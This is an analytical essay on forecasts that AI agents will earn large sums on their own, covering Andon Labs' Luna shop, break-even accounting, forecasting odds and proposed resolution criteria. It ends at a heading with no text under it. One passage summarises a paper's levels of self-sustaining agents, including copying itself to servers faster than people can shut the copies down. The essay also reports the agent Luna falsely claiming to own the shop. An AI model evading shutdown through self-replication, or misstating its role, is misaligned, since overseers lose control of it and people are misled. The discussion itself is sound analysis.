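# Forecasts that AI systems will earn large sums on their own, and how such forecasts have fared

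## What it means for an AI system to earn money on its own

Since 2023 several well-known people in AI have predicted that an AI system will soon make a lot of money with little or no human help. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million. In a later, partly similar test, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI systems, put $100,000 in an account, gave an AI system named Luna a debit card and told it to build a profitable business, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna's shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that five months later the shop had taken in about $20,000, and a little over $60,000 of the starting money was left.

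Whether the AI earned $20,000, lost $40,000, or lost considerably more depends on what one counts, so the terms need defining first.

### Agents, profit and human help

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools (a browser, email, payments, code) that takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. The model only produces text. Software around it turns some of that text into orders, emails and payments, then feeds the results back to the model, which produces the next step. Luna runs on one of the Claude models, made by the company Anthropic. An agent's goal usually comes as written instructions. For an earlier experiment with a vending machine in its office, Anthropic told a Claude model that it owned the machine, that its task was to "generate profits from it", and that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

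Revenue is the money that customers pay. Profit after compute is revenue minus all costs, including the cost of running the model, which is the one people most easily forget with agents. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, so an agent that works around the clock runs up a bill whether or not it sells anything.

An AI system's reported profit or loss can depend mostly on whether the cost of inference, or running the model, is counted. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and the instruction to "make as much money as possible". They had no revenue, and they spent about $360 on real-world transactions and about $2,800 on inference. The experiment therefore lost about $360 if inference is excluded and nearly $3,200 if it is included.

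Luna's figures are less clear. According to etailment, the model bill was about $20,000, roughly the shop's entire revenue, but an SFGATE reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) said revenue was "lagging far behind" the token cost. The account balance also may not reflect every cost. If the shop's revenue went into the same account, about $60,000 must have gone out of it. Rent at $7,500 a month, the figure in Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), comes to $37,500 over five months. After rent and the model bill, only about $2,500 is left for stock, fittings and the wages of two or three employees, which is not believable. Andon Labs is almost certainly paying some of these costs from other funds, which would make the true loss larger than $40,000. Entrepreneur reports that the shop was "down $62,000" after four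 months. That figure may include more of the costs, or someone may have mistaken the remaining balance for the loss.

Human help is any step that a person does for the agent, such as opening an account, signing a contract or correcting a mistake. Andon Market needed a fair amount of it. "We did have to sign the lease," its co-founder Lukas Petersson said in an interview quoted by Moneywise. He added that Luna otherwise had "full autonomy", but the company's staff still approve significant purchases. When one employee kept arriving late, people at Andon Labs prompted Luna to search its memory for an attendance policy it had written and lost track of. Luna recommended dismissal, which the same people reviewed and carried out, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

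Hired staff make it harder to judge whether an AI system earned money on its own. Petersson says his businesses have no human "decision-makers", but Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that this does not mean they have no humans. When a clerk stocks shelves for the agent, the wage is an ordinary cost that honest accounts already include. But the accounts would not show whether the clerk also made decisions for the agent. One of Luna's clerks told a reporter, in a passage that Slashdot reprints, "It's almost like I'm running the store". If that is accurate, the clerk does some of the management that appears to be the agent's.

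Autonomous earning means that an AI agent takes in money from customers or markets and makes the business decisions itself, with little or no human help.

### Four claims that people run together

"AI is making money" can mean at least four things:

- An agent earns money with no human help.
- One person earns a great deal by using agents.
- AI does work for which customers pay.
- AI companies earn large revenues by selling models.

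Suleyman's test concerns an agent acting alone. The other well-known forecast, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has made, is that a person using AI will build a one-person billion-dollar company, meaning a company valued at $1 billion or more with one human worker. Both men predicted more than AI doing saleable work or AI companies selling a lot of it, so those developments don't by themselves show that the forecasts are on track.

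Sales of AI models are particularly poor evidence that AI systems can earn money on their own. The $20,000 that Andon Labs owes for running Luna is a cost to the shop and revenue to Anthropic. If a thousand such shops were all losing money, Anthropic's sales could still be high until the owners gave up. Revenue that lasts for years does suggest that buyers benefit, but the benefit may be faster programming or paperwork, with people making every business decision.

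Doing paid work comes closer to earning money on its own, since an agent must produce something saleable to be paid. But to earn an income, a freelancer must also find clients, agree on prices, notice when a client is unhappy and collect payment. An agent that is given a finished brief does not have to do most of this.

A founder who gets rich using AI agents is weak evidence that the agents can earn money on their own. The founder may have supplied the idea, the contacts and the judgement about when to change course, and it would be hard for an outsider to tell how much of the success to credit to the software. If the founder's wealth is based on the company's valuation, that is an estimate of what the company is worth and can far exceed anything it has earned. Many people are also trying to build companies with AI, and the one who succeeds will be in the news, whereas an experiment that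 names its agents in advance has to report the failures as well.

This also limits what sceptics can conclude. Luna's losses are weak evidence about what a good shopkeeper could do with the same model, and they have little bearing on whether AI companies will prosper. Conversely, an agent that made a profit of $5 a week without any help would prove that autonomous earning is possible, but it would be little progress toward earning $1 million.

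### How much the agent does itself

Earning money "on its own" is a matter of degree. The scale below runs from a tool that a person operates to an agent that covers its own costs with what it earns.

| Step | What the agent does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Responds to single requests, such as drafting an advertisement | Everything else |
| Worker | Completes a whole job | Find the client, set the price, check the result |
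| Manager | Runs a business from day to day: stock, prices, staff rotas | Choose the business, fund it, sign contracts, step in when something goes wrong |
| Founder | Chooses the business and holds the budget | Provide the starting money and the legal identity, pay for the model |
| Self-funder | Does all of the above and pays for its own model, tools and hosting out of earnings | Provide the legal identity and perhaps the first deposit |

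Anthropic's vending machine put the model at the manager step. Luna is a little higher because people decided to open a shop and chose its location, but the agent chose what to sell and whom to hire. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tests agents at the founder step, where they think up their own businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each business started with $1,000, a US bank account and a debit card, and that the rules allowed no human help.

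The Bottleneck Labs agents also chose their own businesses, but they were nowhere near covering their costs. They started with $2,100 in total and ran up a model bill of about $2,800, so somebody else must have paid at least part of it. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes an attempt to make agents fund themselves. Each agent had a limited stock of tokens and would receive a million more for every $100 it deposited in a bitcoin wallet. Its instructions included a warning that it would "die" if it ran out of tokens.

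*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper about AI systems that could sustain themselves without a human sponsor, uses a different scale. Level 1 covers every agent whose sponsor supplies its accounts and computing, so it would include both the vending machine and Luna. At Level 2, an agent controls its own funds and its expected revenue covers its running costs. At Level 3, it can also copy itself to new servers faster than anyone can shut the copies down, and at Level 4 it can also revise its own strategies and code as conditions change. The upper two levels matter a great deal for safety, but most of the differences that matter for judging a forecast about money are within Level 1.

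Suleyman's test requires an AI system to reach at least the founder step. A one-person billion-dollar company could be built with agents that never get past the worker step, if the person is good enough at the rest of the work.

### The break-even condition

Qu and colleagues state the threshold for Level 2 as an inequality:

E[R] ≥ C(inference) + C(tools) + C(cloud) + C(transactions) + C(retries)

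R is the agent's total revenue over some period, such as a week. E[R] is the expected value of R, the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. The right-hand side is what the agent spends to keep running over the same period.

Suppose an agent writes product descriptions for online shops. It attempts ten jobs a week at $12 each, and clients accept and pay for seven on average, so its expected revenue is $84 a week. These figures are invented.

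| Cost | What it covers | Invented weekly figure |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Running the model that does the work | $40 |
| Tools | Outside services that charge per use, such as a search service or a second model | $10 |
| Cloud | Rented server and storage | $7 |
| Transactions | Fees for receiving and sending money | $3 |
| Retries | Model and tool calls wasted on failures and repeats | $15 |

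Costs come to $75 and the agent clears $9 a week, narrowly passing the threshold. If clients accept six jobs in ten instead of seven, revenue falls to $72 and the agent loses $3 a week, before counting any extra retries. If clients accept seven but a person spends half an hour a week sorting out a locked account, that help costs $15 at $30 an hour and turns the $9 surplus into a $6 loss. The inequality has no term for human help because the paper assumes there is none, so anyone who applies it to a real experiment has to add one.

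It also has no term for rent, stock, wages, advertising or refunds, since the paper is about purely digital businesses. These make up most of a shop's costs. Luna estimated that Andon Market needed to make about $500 a day to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. Rent takes $250 of that and the model bill about $130. The remaining $120 or so would hardly pay one clerk, so the estimate was probably too low. Revenue has averaged about $130 a day.

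An agent that earns more than it spends on average can still go bankrupt if it starts with $20 and has a bad first month, so Qu and colleagues have it keep reserves.

The paper concedes that there is "limited evidence" that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions, and that evaluations seldom measure revenue and running costs together. In one of its examples, a developer reported on LinkedIn that his agent had published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, which is at most ten cents a post. The paper doesn't give the agent's costs, so it is unclear whether the agent made a profit. An agent using a cheap model might write and publish a post for less than ten cents, but one that researches and revises each post very likely would not.

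The paper is optimistic because an agent needs only one narrow line of business, which need not be profitable all the time, and because the cost of running models keeps falling. It cites one system whose maker reports a running cost of about a dollar an hour. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some agents to break even, but a weaker one for expecting large profits, because models get cheaper for every competitor too. The paper itself expects agents to push down pay for standardised digital work, which would also push down the prices agents can charge.

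Breaking even is far short of Suleyman's target, since turning $100,000 into $1 million takes $900,000 of profit. The invented agent above makes $468 a year, so about 1,900 copies of it would have to run for a year to make that much. Copying software is cheap, but it would be hard to find more than 13,000 jobs a week that pay the same $12.

### Who owns the money

The agent Luna told Sherwood News in an interview, "I own and operate Andon Market." Luna does not own the shop, and whether it operates the shop is arguable. News Anyway reports that the shop is a subsidiary in a chain of companies that Andon Labs fully owns. Andon Labs is also the legal employer of the staff.

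An AI is not currently a legal person, so it cannot own assets or enter a binding contract, and a human or a company has to hold the bank account. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that setting up a shell company or a trust for the agent does not remove this dependence, because these still have human directors or beneficiaries. Xu wants agents to use blockchains instead. Anyone who has a cryptocurrency wallet's secret key can control the wallet, and software can hold a key without providing identity documents.

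An agent can control money without legally owning it. Control also does not make the agent answerable for what it does with the money. Qu and colleagues note that courts generally look to the developer, the deployer or the operator when an AI system causes harm. They also expect that early self-funding agents will mostly share a wallet with their developers or pay them a cut, since developers will want the income.

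## The forecasts and the reasons given for them

Journalists have repeated Suleyman's and Amodei's forecasts many times. They have given several different deadlines for Suleyman's forecast and have attached a confidence level to Amodei's that is hard to trace back to him.

### The modern Turing test and its deadlines

Suleyman was running Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up, when he described his test to Bloomberg in June 2023. In Alan Turing's original test, from 1950, a person exchanges text with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. Suleyman thought chatbots had made Turing's test obsolete. It "doesn't tell us anything about what the system can do or understand", he said in remarks quoted in Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated*.

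He wanted to measure what he calls artificial capable intelligence, programs that can set goals and carry out complex tasks with very little human intervention. He considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed human abilities in general, a more distant goal. Language Log's *Touring the Turing Test again* reprints the Bloomberg passage with the steps of the test. The AI would find an opportunity in online retail, produce blueprints for a product, find a manufacturer on a site like Alibaba, and sell the product on Amazon or Walmart.com.

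The next month, in a column for MIT Technology Review, Suleyman reduced the test to one instruction: "Go make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting with $100,000. The AI would have to negotiate contracts, deal with manufacturers and run marketing campaigns, according to the magazine Information Age. In a passage of the column reprinted in Manifold's *Will AI make a net income of at least $1 mln*, Suleyman allows people to help by approving "various points", opening the bank account and signing documents.

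Turning $100,000 into $1 million within a year would be a remarkable result for any business. It takes growth of about 47% a month over six months, or 21% a month over a full year. If the AI kept 20 cents of every dollar of sales after all its costs, it would need $4.5 million in sales to make the $900,000 profit.

Reports of Suleyman's deadline differ. Bloomberg wrote that he expected an AI to pass "sometime in the next two years", so by June 2025. In *The Coming Wave*, a summary of their 2023 book of the same name, Bhaskar and Suleyman expected artificial capable intelligence in "the next two to five years", or between about late 2025 and late 2028. Business Insider (2024) reported that Suleyman, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2024, was "pretty sure" that AI would be able to run a business within five years, and "certainly before the end of the decade". *3 tech pioneers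 on the biggest AI breakthroughs* (Fell, 2024), on the Forum's website, gives "within the next decade", which is probably a loose version of the same remark.

By December 2025 Suleyman ran Microsoft's AI division and was again forecasting two years, according to notes on the podcast episode *Moonshots EP 216* (2025). A second set of notes, TeamDay's *Mustafa Suleyman*, also gives two years, with 2027 as the date.

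Another estimate, three to five years, comes from a 2024 speech by Nina Schick, the founder of Tamang Ventures, not from Suleyman. It appears in the headline of Analytics India Magazine's *AI to Generate $1 Million On its Own in 3-5 Years*, an article mostly about his test. Schick gave the AI six months to make the money.

Most of Suleyman's dates are compatible if he always had a range in mind. The two-year deadline from June 2023 would be the early end of "two to five years", and the five years he gave at Davos would be roughly the late end. The end of 2027 also falls inside the original range. The two-year deadline is Bloomberg's paraphrase, so Bloomberg may have presented the early end as his best guess.

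It is also possible that Suleyman did expect success by mid-2025 and then moved the date by two and a half years. A reader commenting on Language Log's post in June 2023 predicted something like this, writing that the goal would "always be 2 years into the future", like fusion power that is always 20 years away.

The Davos forecast also differs in that it names no sum of money, so a small shop that an AI ran at a profit might satisfy it. But Suleyman added that the ability would be "widely available for very cheap", possibly in open-source software, which is a stronger claim than one success by one company. It therefore makes sense to check whether AI can turn $100,000 into $1 million by the end of 2027, and whether cheap AI that can run a business is widespread by the end of 2029.

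### A billion-dollar company with one worker

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that he and other technology executives had a betting pool on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. Such a company "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen", he told Reddit's co-founder Alexis Ohanian. Altman made the remark at a conference in September 2023, and Confino (2024) published it the following February in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*. He gave no year of his own, so the forecast can't be proved wrong.

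At Anthropic's developer conference in May 2025, someone asked Amodei when the first billion-dollar company with one human employee would appear, and he answered 2026. Mike Krieger, a co-founder of Instagram and then Anthropic's chief product officer, supported him. "I built a billion-dollar company with 13 people", Krieger said, according to Inshorts' *Billion-dollar company with just 1 human employee coming in 2026*.

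*The Neurological Edge* (SUCCESS, 2026) and *The First Trillion-Dollar Company With No Employees* (Frey, 2026) report that Amodei was 70% to 80% confident. Both are second-hand accounts from about a year after the event, and neither puts the number in quotation marks. *The Neurological Edge* also says that a reporter asked the question, but according to notes on Amodei's appearance at the 2026 conference, Krieger asked it. The figure may well be right, but it is safer to describe it as reported than as Amodei's own words.

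Dario Amodei repeated the forecast at the conference in May 2026. "We're actually on track to achieve it," he said, according to Eastern Eye's *Anthropic CEO says first one-person £740 million AI company could emerge*. According to the notes on *A Conversation with Dario Amodei & Daniela Amodei* (2026), he added that seven months remained in the year, "an eternity on the exponential". He said two-person companies built with AI had already reached $1 billion, and that one person had a company worth several hundred million.

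Suleyman, Altman and Amodei all lead organisations that sell AI, so a bold forecast also advertises their products. Amodei is more cautious when his own company's money is at stake. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, quotes him as saying that if Anthropic spent as though its fastest growth forecasts were certain and he were "just off by a year", "then you go bankrupt". He may still be sincere about the one-person company, but his forecast for it makes no allowance for an error of a year, which he evidently thinks is quite possible.

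### Odds on forecasting platforms

Metaculus is a website that combines probability estimates from its users. In April 2024 it opened *Will AI successfully act on the instruction, “Go make $1 million”* (2024), a question on whether an AI will pass Suleyman's test before 1 January 2030. In January 2025 the combined estimate was 16.3%, from 57 forecasters, and Metaculus gave a range of 3% to 30%. By 30 October 2025 the estimate was 13%, from 65 forecasters.

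On that October day, Metaculus users were far more confident that an AI would pass a test of conversation. On the question Barnett (2020), they gave an 85% chance that a computer will pass a version of Turing's original test by 2029. So they would probably agree with Suleyman that earning money is a harder test than talking. But he expects an AI to pass the money test by the end of 2027, and they thought that unlikely even with two more years.

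Some of their doubt may be about the question's conditions rather than AI's abilities. The answer can be yes only if someone gives an AI $100,000, chooses online retail over easier ways to make money, and makes it public. An AI could be capable of passing and never get the chance. The estimate also comes from few people and predates every model released in 2026.

The Manifold question, a small play-money market, gave a 15% chance in April 2025 that an AI would make $1 million from $100,000 by August 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the Metaculus estimate of 16.3% from three months earlier, because Metaculus allowed more than three extra years. If both were right, an AI that had not succeeded by August 2026 would have almost no chance of succeeding by 2030, which is implausible. Manifold allows the AI twelve months to make the money instead of "a few", which makes its version a little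 easier, but hardly enough to explain why the estimates are so close. Both are better read as rough judgments that success is unlikely but not absurd.

### Why it might happen soon

People who expect large autonomous earnings soon start from how fast AI models have improved. Amodei bases his confidence on scaling laws, regular patterns in how models get better as developers spend more on training them. He says he drew the graphs over a decade ago and has watched the predictions come true. In January 2026 he told an audience at Davos that models would replace the work of all software developers within a year, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, anyone with an idea for a software company will be able to pay to run a model instead of hiring engineers.

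His forecasts have sometimes been too low. Anthropic planned for its revenue and usage to grow at most tenfold in a year, but in the first quarter of 2026 they grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold, roughly tripling in three months. This is a fair reason not to dismiss his other forecasts. But scaling laws describe what models can do, and Anthropic's growth reflects how many people pay to use them, so neither predicts what one new business will earn.

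Running a business also requires work that stays coherent over months. In 2023 Suleyman described GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as good at outlining a strategy and drafting some copy. Information Age reports that he thought an AI would need to break large goals into smaller ones, remember what it had done, and have up-to-date information about the business to go further. In May 2026 Amodei described one way to get there, in which an agent assigns tasks to other agents, which assign parts of those tasks in turn. One person can then direct many agents, much as a manager directs a staff.

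Suleyman's other reason, given in his 2023 column, is that "most of global GDP is mediated in some way through screen-based interfaces", which an AI can use too. He also expects AI to manage business before science. Scientific discovery requires new knowledge, he argues, whereas business tasks come with plenty of training data and with people who can correct the AI as it works. This argument is plausible for running an ordinary business but less convincing for his own test, because a business that grows tenfold in a few months has usually found something its competitors missed, and there is little training data for finding such things.

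Falling prices also support the forecasts. According to the notes on *Moonshots EP 216*, Suleyman said that the cost of inference had dropped about a hundredfold in two years, which had surprised him more than the gains in ability. TeamDay puts the drop at 100 to 1,000 times, so the exact figure is uncertain.

Another hundredfold drop in model prices would cut the model bill at Luna's shop to about $200, but the shop would still lose money because its rent alone was higher than its revenue. The Bottleneck Labs agents would still have had no revenue. Cheaper models most help a business that already has customers and whose main cost is running the model.

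Agents can also work day and night, and their owner can run many copies at once. This makes an impressive success more likely even if the typical agent is bad at business. As an invented example, suppose an agent has a 0.5% chance of turning $100,000 into $1 million. If somebody runs 500 of them and their chances are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. The owner would have invested $50 million and, if the failures lost everything, could expect to get back about $2.5 million. Real copies of one model would probably have similar ideas and fail together. Many founders will likewise try to build one-person companies, and Amodei's forecast comes true if just one of them succeeds.

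The case for the one-person company depends more on the kind of business than on how good the agents are. James Currier, a partner at the venture capital firm NFX, told Confino that a software company can do without most of the divisions a carmaker needs, because its founder builds the product once, updates it occasionally, and otherwise mostly has to find users. Alex Gurevich of Javelin Venture Partners also thinks consumer software is the most likely field. He considers an online shop selling directly to customers another strong candidate. He thinks software for large companies is a weaker one, because those buyers expect regular customer service and better security. Frey reports that Amodei named proprietary trading (a firm trading with its own money), developer tools and automated customer service as candidates.

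Some companies became very valuable or profitable with few employees before the current AI boom. Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion in 2012. The dating website Plenty of Fish made $10 million in profit in 2008 with its founder, Markus Frind, as the only employee.

These examples are weak evidence that AI is bringing a one-person billion-dollar company closer, though they make one easier to imagine. Instagram was worth about $77 million per employee without using language models. According to Frey, the average AI company that reaches a $1 billion valuation today has about 200 employees, or $5 million of value per employee. Frey adds that the number of employees has been falling sharply. Plenty of Fish had grown to about 75 employees by the time it sold for $575 million in 2015.

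### Why it might take longer

An agent that runs a business for months has many chances to make an expensive mistake. If it makes ten important decisions a day and gets 99.9% of them right, it has only a 37% chance of going 100 days without a serious error. This calculation overstates the problem if the agent can notice and repair its mistakes, as human managers routinely do. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether agents recover from errors or build on them, which is hard to judge from a model's performance on short tasks.

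Founders may also keep some decisions for themselves. Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University who studies trust in AI, told Confino that most would not let an AI handle the most critical tasks, such as analysing a contract with a major client, because one error could be disastrous. A one-person company could still operate, since the founder could read the contract, but this limits how much it can do while the founder is asleep.

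Amodei himself has pointed out that when one part of a job speeds up, the other parts become the bottleneck, which programmers know as Amdahl's law. If writing code takes 60% of the time needed to launch a product and AI makes it instant, the launch is only two and a half times as fast, because the other 40% still takes as long as before. Amodei named security, verification and design quality as the bottlenecks, and said the next step was to speed those up too.

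Angela Jiang said at the same Anthropic conference in 2026 that the technology for a billion-dollar solo company already existed, but that success would depend on whether the idea caught on in the market, according to Eastern Eye. Currier had said in 2024 that "the technology is waiting for us". If they are right, better models will not necessarily bring such a company sooner, because a good idea and people who want to buy it are still missing.

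Dan Sutera, a co-founder of the website design start-up Muse, expects the successful founder to be a salesperson, because he doubts that an AI can close a sale with a major client. Currier would bet on three people rather than one. He argues that people who work alone get lonely and "end up making bad decisions".

Legally, an agent needs a person or a company to act for it, and Suleyman's test allows for this. Amodei allowed for it by narrowing his forecast. According to SUCCESS, he expected the first one-person billion-dollar company to be in a business without much "human-institution-centric stuff". The narrower forecast is more plausible, but it excludes much of the economy, including most businesses that depend on large contracts or government approval.

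Competition is probably the most serious difficulty, and the forecasters' own predictions imply more of it. Amodei told The Wall Street Journal in a 2026 interview that software would become cheap, "maybe essentially free", according to Mint's *Software jobs as we know them may soon cease to exist*. If so, a single founder can build almost any program, but so can the founder's customers and rivals. A one-person software company would then need something hard to copy, such as many users, a trusted name or exclusive data. Some company may well have one of these, but AI that writes code does not supply it.

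Suleyman's Davos forecast has the same weakness. The first agent that can reliably find products with a tenfold return could make a great deal of money. Once everyone can use such agents cheaply, thousands of them will compete for the same products, factories and advertisements, and the return will shrink. An AI is therefore most likely to pass the $1 million test soon after it becomes able to, before other AIs can do the same.

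Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, raises a more basic objection. He argues that large language models, the technology behind today's leading AI systems, will never reach humanlike intelligence and that a completely different approach is needed, according to Fortune (2026). If he is right, some of Amodei's larger predictions are unlikely to come true. But an agent doesn't need humanlike intelligence to sell kitchen gadgets at a profit, and Suleyman proposed his category of capable AI to separate practical ability from humanlike intelligence. LeCun's argument counts against autonomous earning only if running a business requires the abilities he thinks these models lack.

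Failing the test would not prove much about intelligence either. Language Log pointed out in 2023 that many intelligent and capable people would do badly at it. Most people would not turn $100,000 into $1 million in a few months, so an AI could be as good at business as an ordinary shopkeeper and still fall far short.

### The forecasts side by side

| Who and when | Claim | Deadline | Stated confidence | Type of claim |
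|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman, June 2023, as Bloomberg reported it | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | June 2025 | None reported | Agent, with minimal human help |
| Bhaskar and Suleyman, 2023 | AI achieves a wide range of goals on its own; making $1 million online is the sign | Late 2025 to late 2028 | None | Agent |
| Altman, September 2023 | A one-person billion-dollar company | None | "Will happen" | Person using AI |
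| Suleyman, January 2024 | AI that can make and sell a product for profit is cheap and widely available | January 2029, or the end of 2029 at the latest | "Pretty sure"; "certainly" for the later date | Agent, no sum named |
| Schick, 2024 | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million in six months | 2027 to 2029 | None reported | Agent |
| Manifold users, April 2025 | An AI makes $1 million from $100,000 within twelve months | August 2026 | 15% | Agent, with minimal human help |
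| Amodei, May 2025, repeated May 2026 | A one-person billion-dollar company | End of 2026 | 70% to 80%, second-hand | Person using AI |
| Metaculus users, October 2025 | An AI makes $1 million from $100,000 in a few months | End of 2029 | 13% | Agent |
| Suleyman, December 2025, from notes on a podcast | An AI turns $100,000 into $1 million | End of 2027 | None reported | Agent |

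## How to turn such a forecast into a fair test

In January 2026 Suleyman posted his test on X as a single question: "Can an agent take $100k and legally turn it into $1M?" Telecomlive reprints the post, and Agarwal (2026), in *Can AI take $100,000 & legally turn it into $1 million*, reported it on 6 January. This version adds the word "legally" to his 2023 instruction but omits the retail platform and the time limit, so an agent could pass by buying a flat and selling it decades later.

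Forecasting platforms deal with such gaps by writing resolution criteria, the conditions that decide whether a forecast came true. Precise criteria are hard to write. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be "out of power", which could also mean that something prevented him from fulfilling his duties. It is unclear whether that would include missing a key meeting because he was stuck in a lift. Claims about money are even more ambiguous, and a company that wants to announce a success can choose whichever reading suits its results.

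### The starting money and the profit

The criteria have to count profit, not the bank balance, because an agent could have $1 million in the bank on its first day by borrowing $900,000 of it. Similarly, according to a note on a Manifold question about an agent that trades in the site's play-money markets, someone has to separate the agent's trading gains from loans, bonuses and withdrawals before calling it profitable.

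Revenue is even easier to inflate. An agent that buys phones for $500 and sells them for $480 will reach $1 million in sales after about 2,100 phones, and will have lost about $42,000.

Suleyman's wording implies $900,000 of profit, but The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes the goal as $1 million of profit, and Manifold also requires net income of $1 million. Either figure would work, as long as the organisers choose one before they see the result.

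The organisers should charge the agent for running its model, at the public price even if they made the model themselves, and take the cost out of the $100,000. Otherwise the agent effectively starts with more than $100,000, and it could use $2 million of computing to earn $900,000 and still pass. The argument against charging is that models keep getting cheaper, so a loss caused by this year's prices is weak evidence that the agent is bad at business.

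Fame also gives an agent an advantage, as starting capital does. If a well-known AI company announces that its agent is selling T-shirts, many people will buy one out of curiosity, but an unknown seller couldn't count on those sales. The agent could avoid this advantage by trading under another name until the test ends. Manifold's *Will an AI autonomously earn more than $10,000 not through financial trading*, a question about a smaller version of the test, allows the AI to use a pseudonym.

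### Time, legality and the kind of business

The test needs a time limit, because an agent could otherwise pass by putting $100,000 in an index fund and waiting. At 7% a year, the fund would reach $1 million in 34 years. Suleyman's original "few months" rules this out, but it favours an agent that happens to catch a craze and leaves little time to have a product designed, manufactured and shipped. Twelve months, Manifold's choice, seems fairer. Any twelve months include one Christmas season, so the starting date matters less.

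The clock should start when the agent first spends money. If the organisers let the agent try 20 products and start the clock only when one begins to sell, they have removed most of the difficulty. The forecast also needs a calendar date by which the run must end.

It is harder to decide whether to allow every legal business. Choosing the business is part of the skill that Suleyman wants to measure, and a ban on trading would exclude an agent that was good at it. But trading and betting can produce a tenfold return by chance, and an outsider can't easily tell such luck from skill. For a single run, the safer rule is the one in Manifold's $10,000 question, which excludes financial trading, gambling and anything else where someone could run many agents and wait for one to get lucky.

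The same question's author requires a "voluntary transaction", to rule out theft. This requirement is too weak, because fraud victims often pay willingly. An agent could take 25,000 orders at $40 for a gadget that doesn't exist and have $1 million with hardly any costs, until the customers ask for refunds. So the accounts should stay open for perhaps 90 days after the last sale, and a lawyer should check the agent's licences, taxes and advertising claims. Some violations come to light only years later, so any success is provisional on this point.

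### Human help and who checks it

Suleyman lets a person "approve various points". If an agent proposes 20 products and a person approves one, that person has chosen the product, even though it will appear in the records as the agent's proposal.

Manifold handles this better. Its agent may employ people or accept volunteers, but it has to be the "final decision-maker". It can hire a designer, for instance, but must decide for itself whether the design is good enough. Its builders may do only what the law requires a human to do. A total ban on human help would be easier to check, but it would prevent the agent from opening a bank account, and ordinary businesses hire people too.

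Manifold's rule doesn't cover repairs. Engineers who rewrite the agent's instructions after a bad month are helping it, and so is anyone who restarts it from an earlier point after a costly mistake. The organisers could forbid changes during the run, but it is probably more practical to allow repairs that keep the software working, record them all, and charge for the time at a normal wage. They should also record any veto made for safety or legal reasons, since a long list of vetoes would show that the agent could not run the business alone.

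Somebody outside the company has to check all this. Manifold accepts a credible media article, a research paper or a company blog post as proof. That makes the question easy to settle, but the blog post may come from the company that sells the model. An independent accountant with access to the bank statements, the sales platform and the model bill would be much better. A second person, who understands the software, has to read the agent's log to find out who made the decisions.

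### Luck and unreported failures

An agent could stake its $100,000 on a single bet that pays $1 million one time in ten and nothing otherwise. The bet is fair because the average payout equals the stake. No system of fair bets has a better chance of reaching $1 million, because fair betting leaves the average final balance at $100,000, and the average would be higher if more than one run in ten ended with $1 million. A real casino keeps a share, so the true chance is a little lower.

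If ten agents each independently place a bet with a 10% chance of winning, the chance that all of them lose is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one wins is about 65%.

| Successes in ten runs | Chance from gambling alone |
|---|---|
| At least one | 65% |
| At least two | 26% |
| At least three | 7% |
| At least four | 1.3% |

Gambling would usually produce one winner among ten runs. The runs cost $1 million in total, so a single winner with $1 million only recovers the stakes. Four winners would be hard to explain by luck.

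Failed runs can reverse the conclusion. A skilled agent that succeeds half the time is five times as likely as the gambler, who succeeds 10% of the time, to succeed in a single run announced in advance. If the company instead makes ten runs in secret and publishes one success, that result is only about 1.5 times as likely with the skilled agent. The skilled agent would almost always succeed at least once in ten runs, but the gambler would do so 65% of the time. If the company then discloses that the other nine runs failed, the full record is about 40 times as likely with the gambler, so gambling becomes the better explanation.

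Selective reporting can happen without anyone being dishonest. If ten companies each made one run and nine lost money, those nine might see no reason to publicise the result. The remedy is to register every run publicly before it starts and report each one, including any that the organisers stop early.

The figures in the table also hold only if the runs are independent, and runs by copies of one model may not be. If all ten make the same bet at one-in-ten odds, there is a one-in-ten chance that they all win, so even a perfect score could be luck. The organisers can reduce this problem by starting the runs in different months and in different product categories. A large number of customers also helps, because a shop that earns $900,000 from 30,000 orders has had to satisfy many people, while a gambler's profit may come from one event. The shop may still have been lucky in its choice of product.

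With these choices made, Suleyman's question might read:

> By 31 December 2027, has an AI agent made at least $900,000 of profit within 12 months, starting with no more than $100,000? The $100,000 must cover the cost of using the model at its public price. The profit must come from legal sales of goods or services to at least 1,000 unrelated customers, not from trading or gambling. The agent makes every business decision. Its organisers do only what the law requires a human to do, plus technical repairs that they record and charge for. An independent accountant checks the books 90 days after the last sale, and an independent engineer checks the log. The organisers register all runs in advance and publish every result.

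One success under these rules would make the forecast literally true. Four successes in ten varied runs would be a reasonable standard for showing that an agent can do it reliably. Ten runs would require $1 million of starting money, which a large AI company can easily afford. Smaller stakes are cheaper but make the test weaker, because a tenfold return on $1,000 may need only a few dozen good sales.

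### A one-person company worth $1 billion

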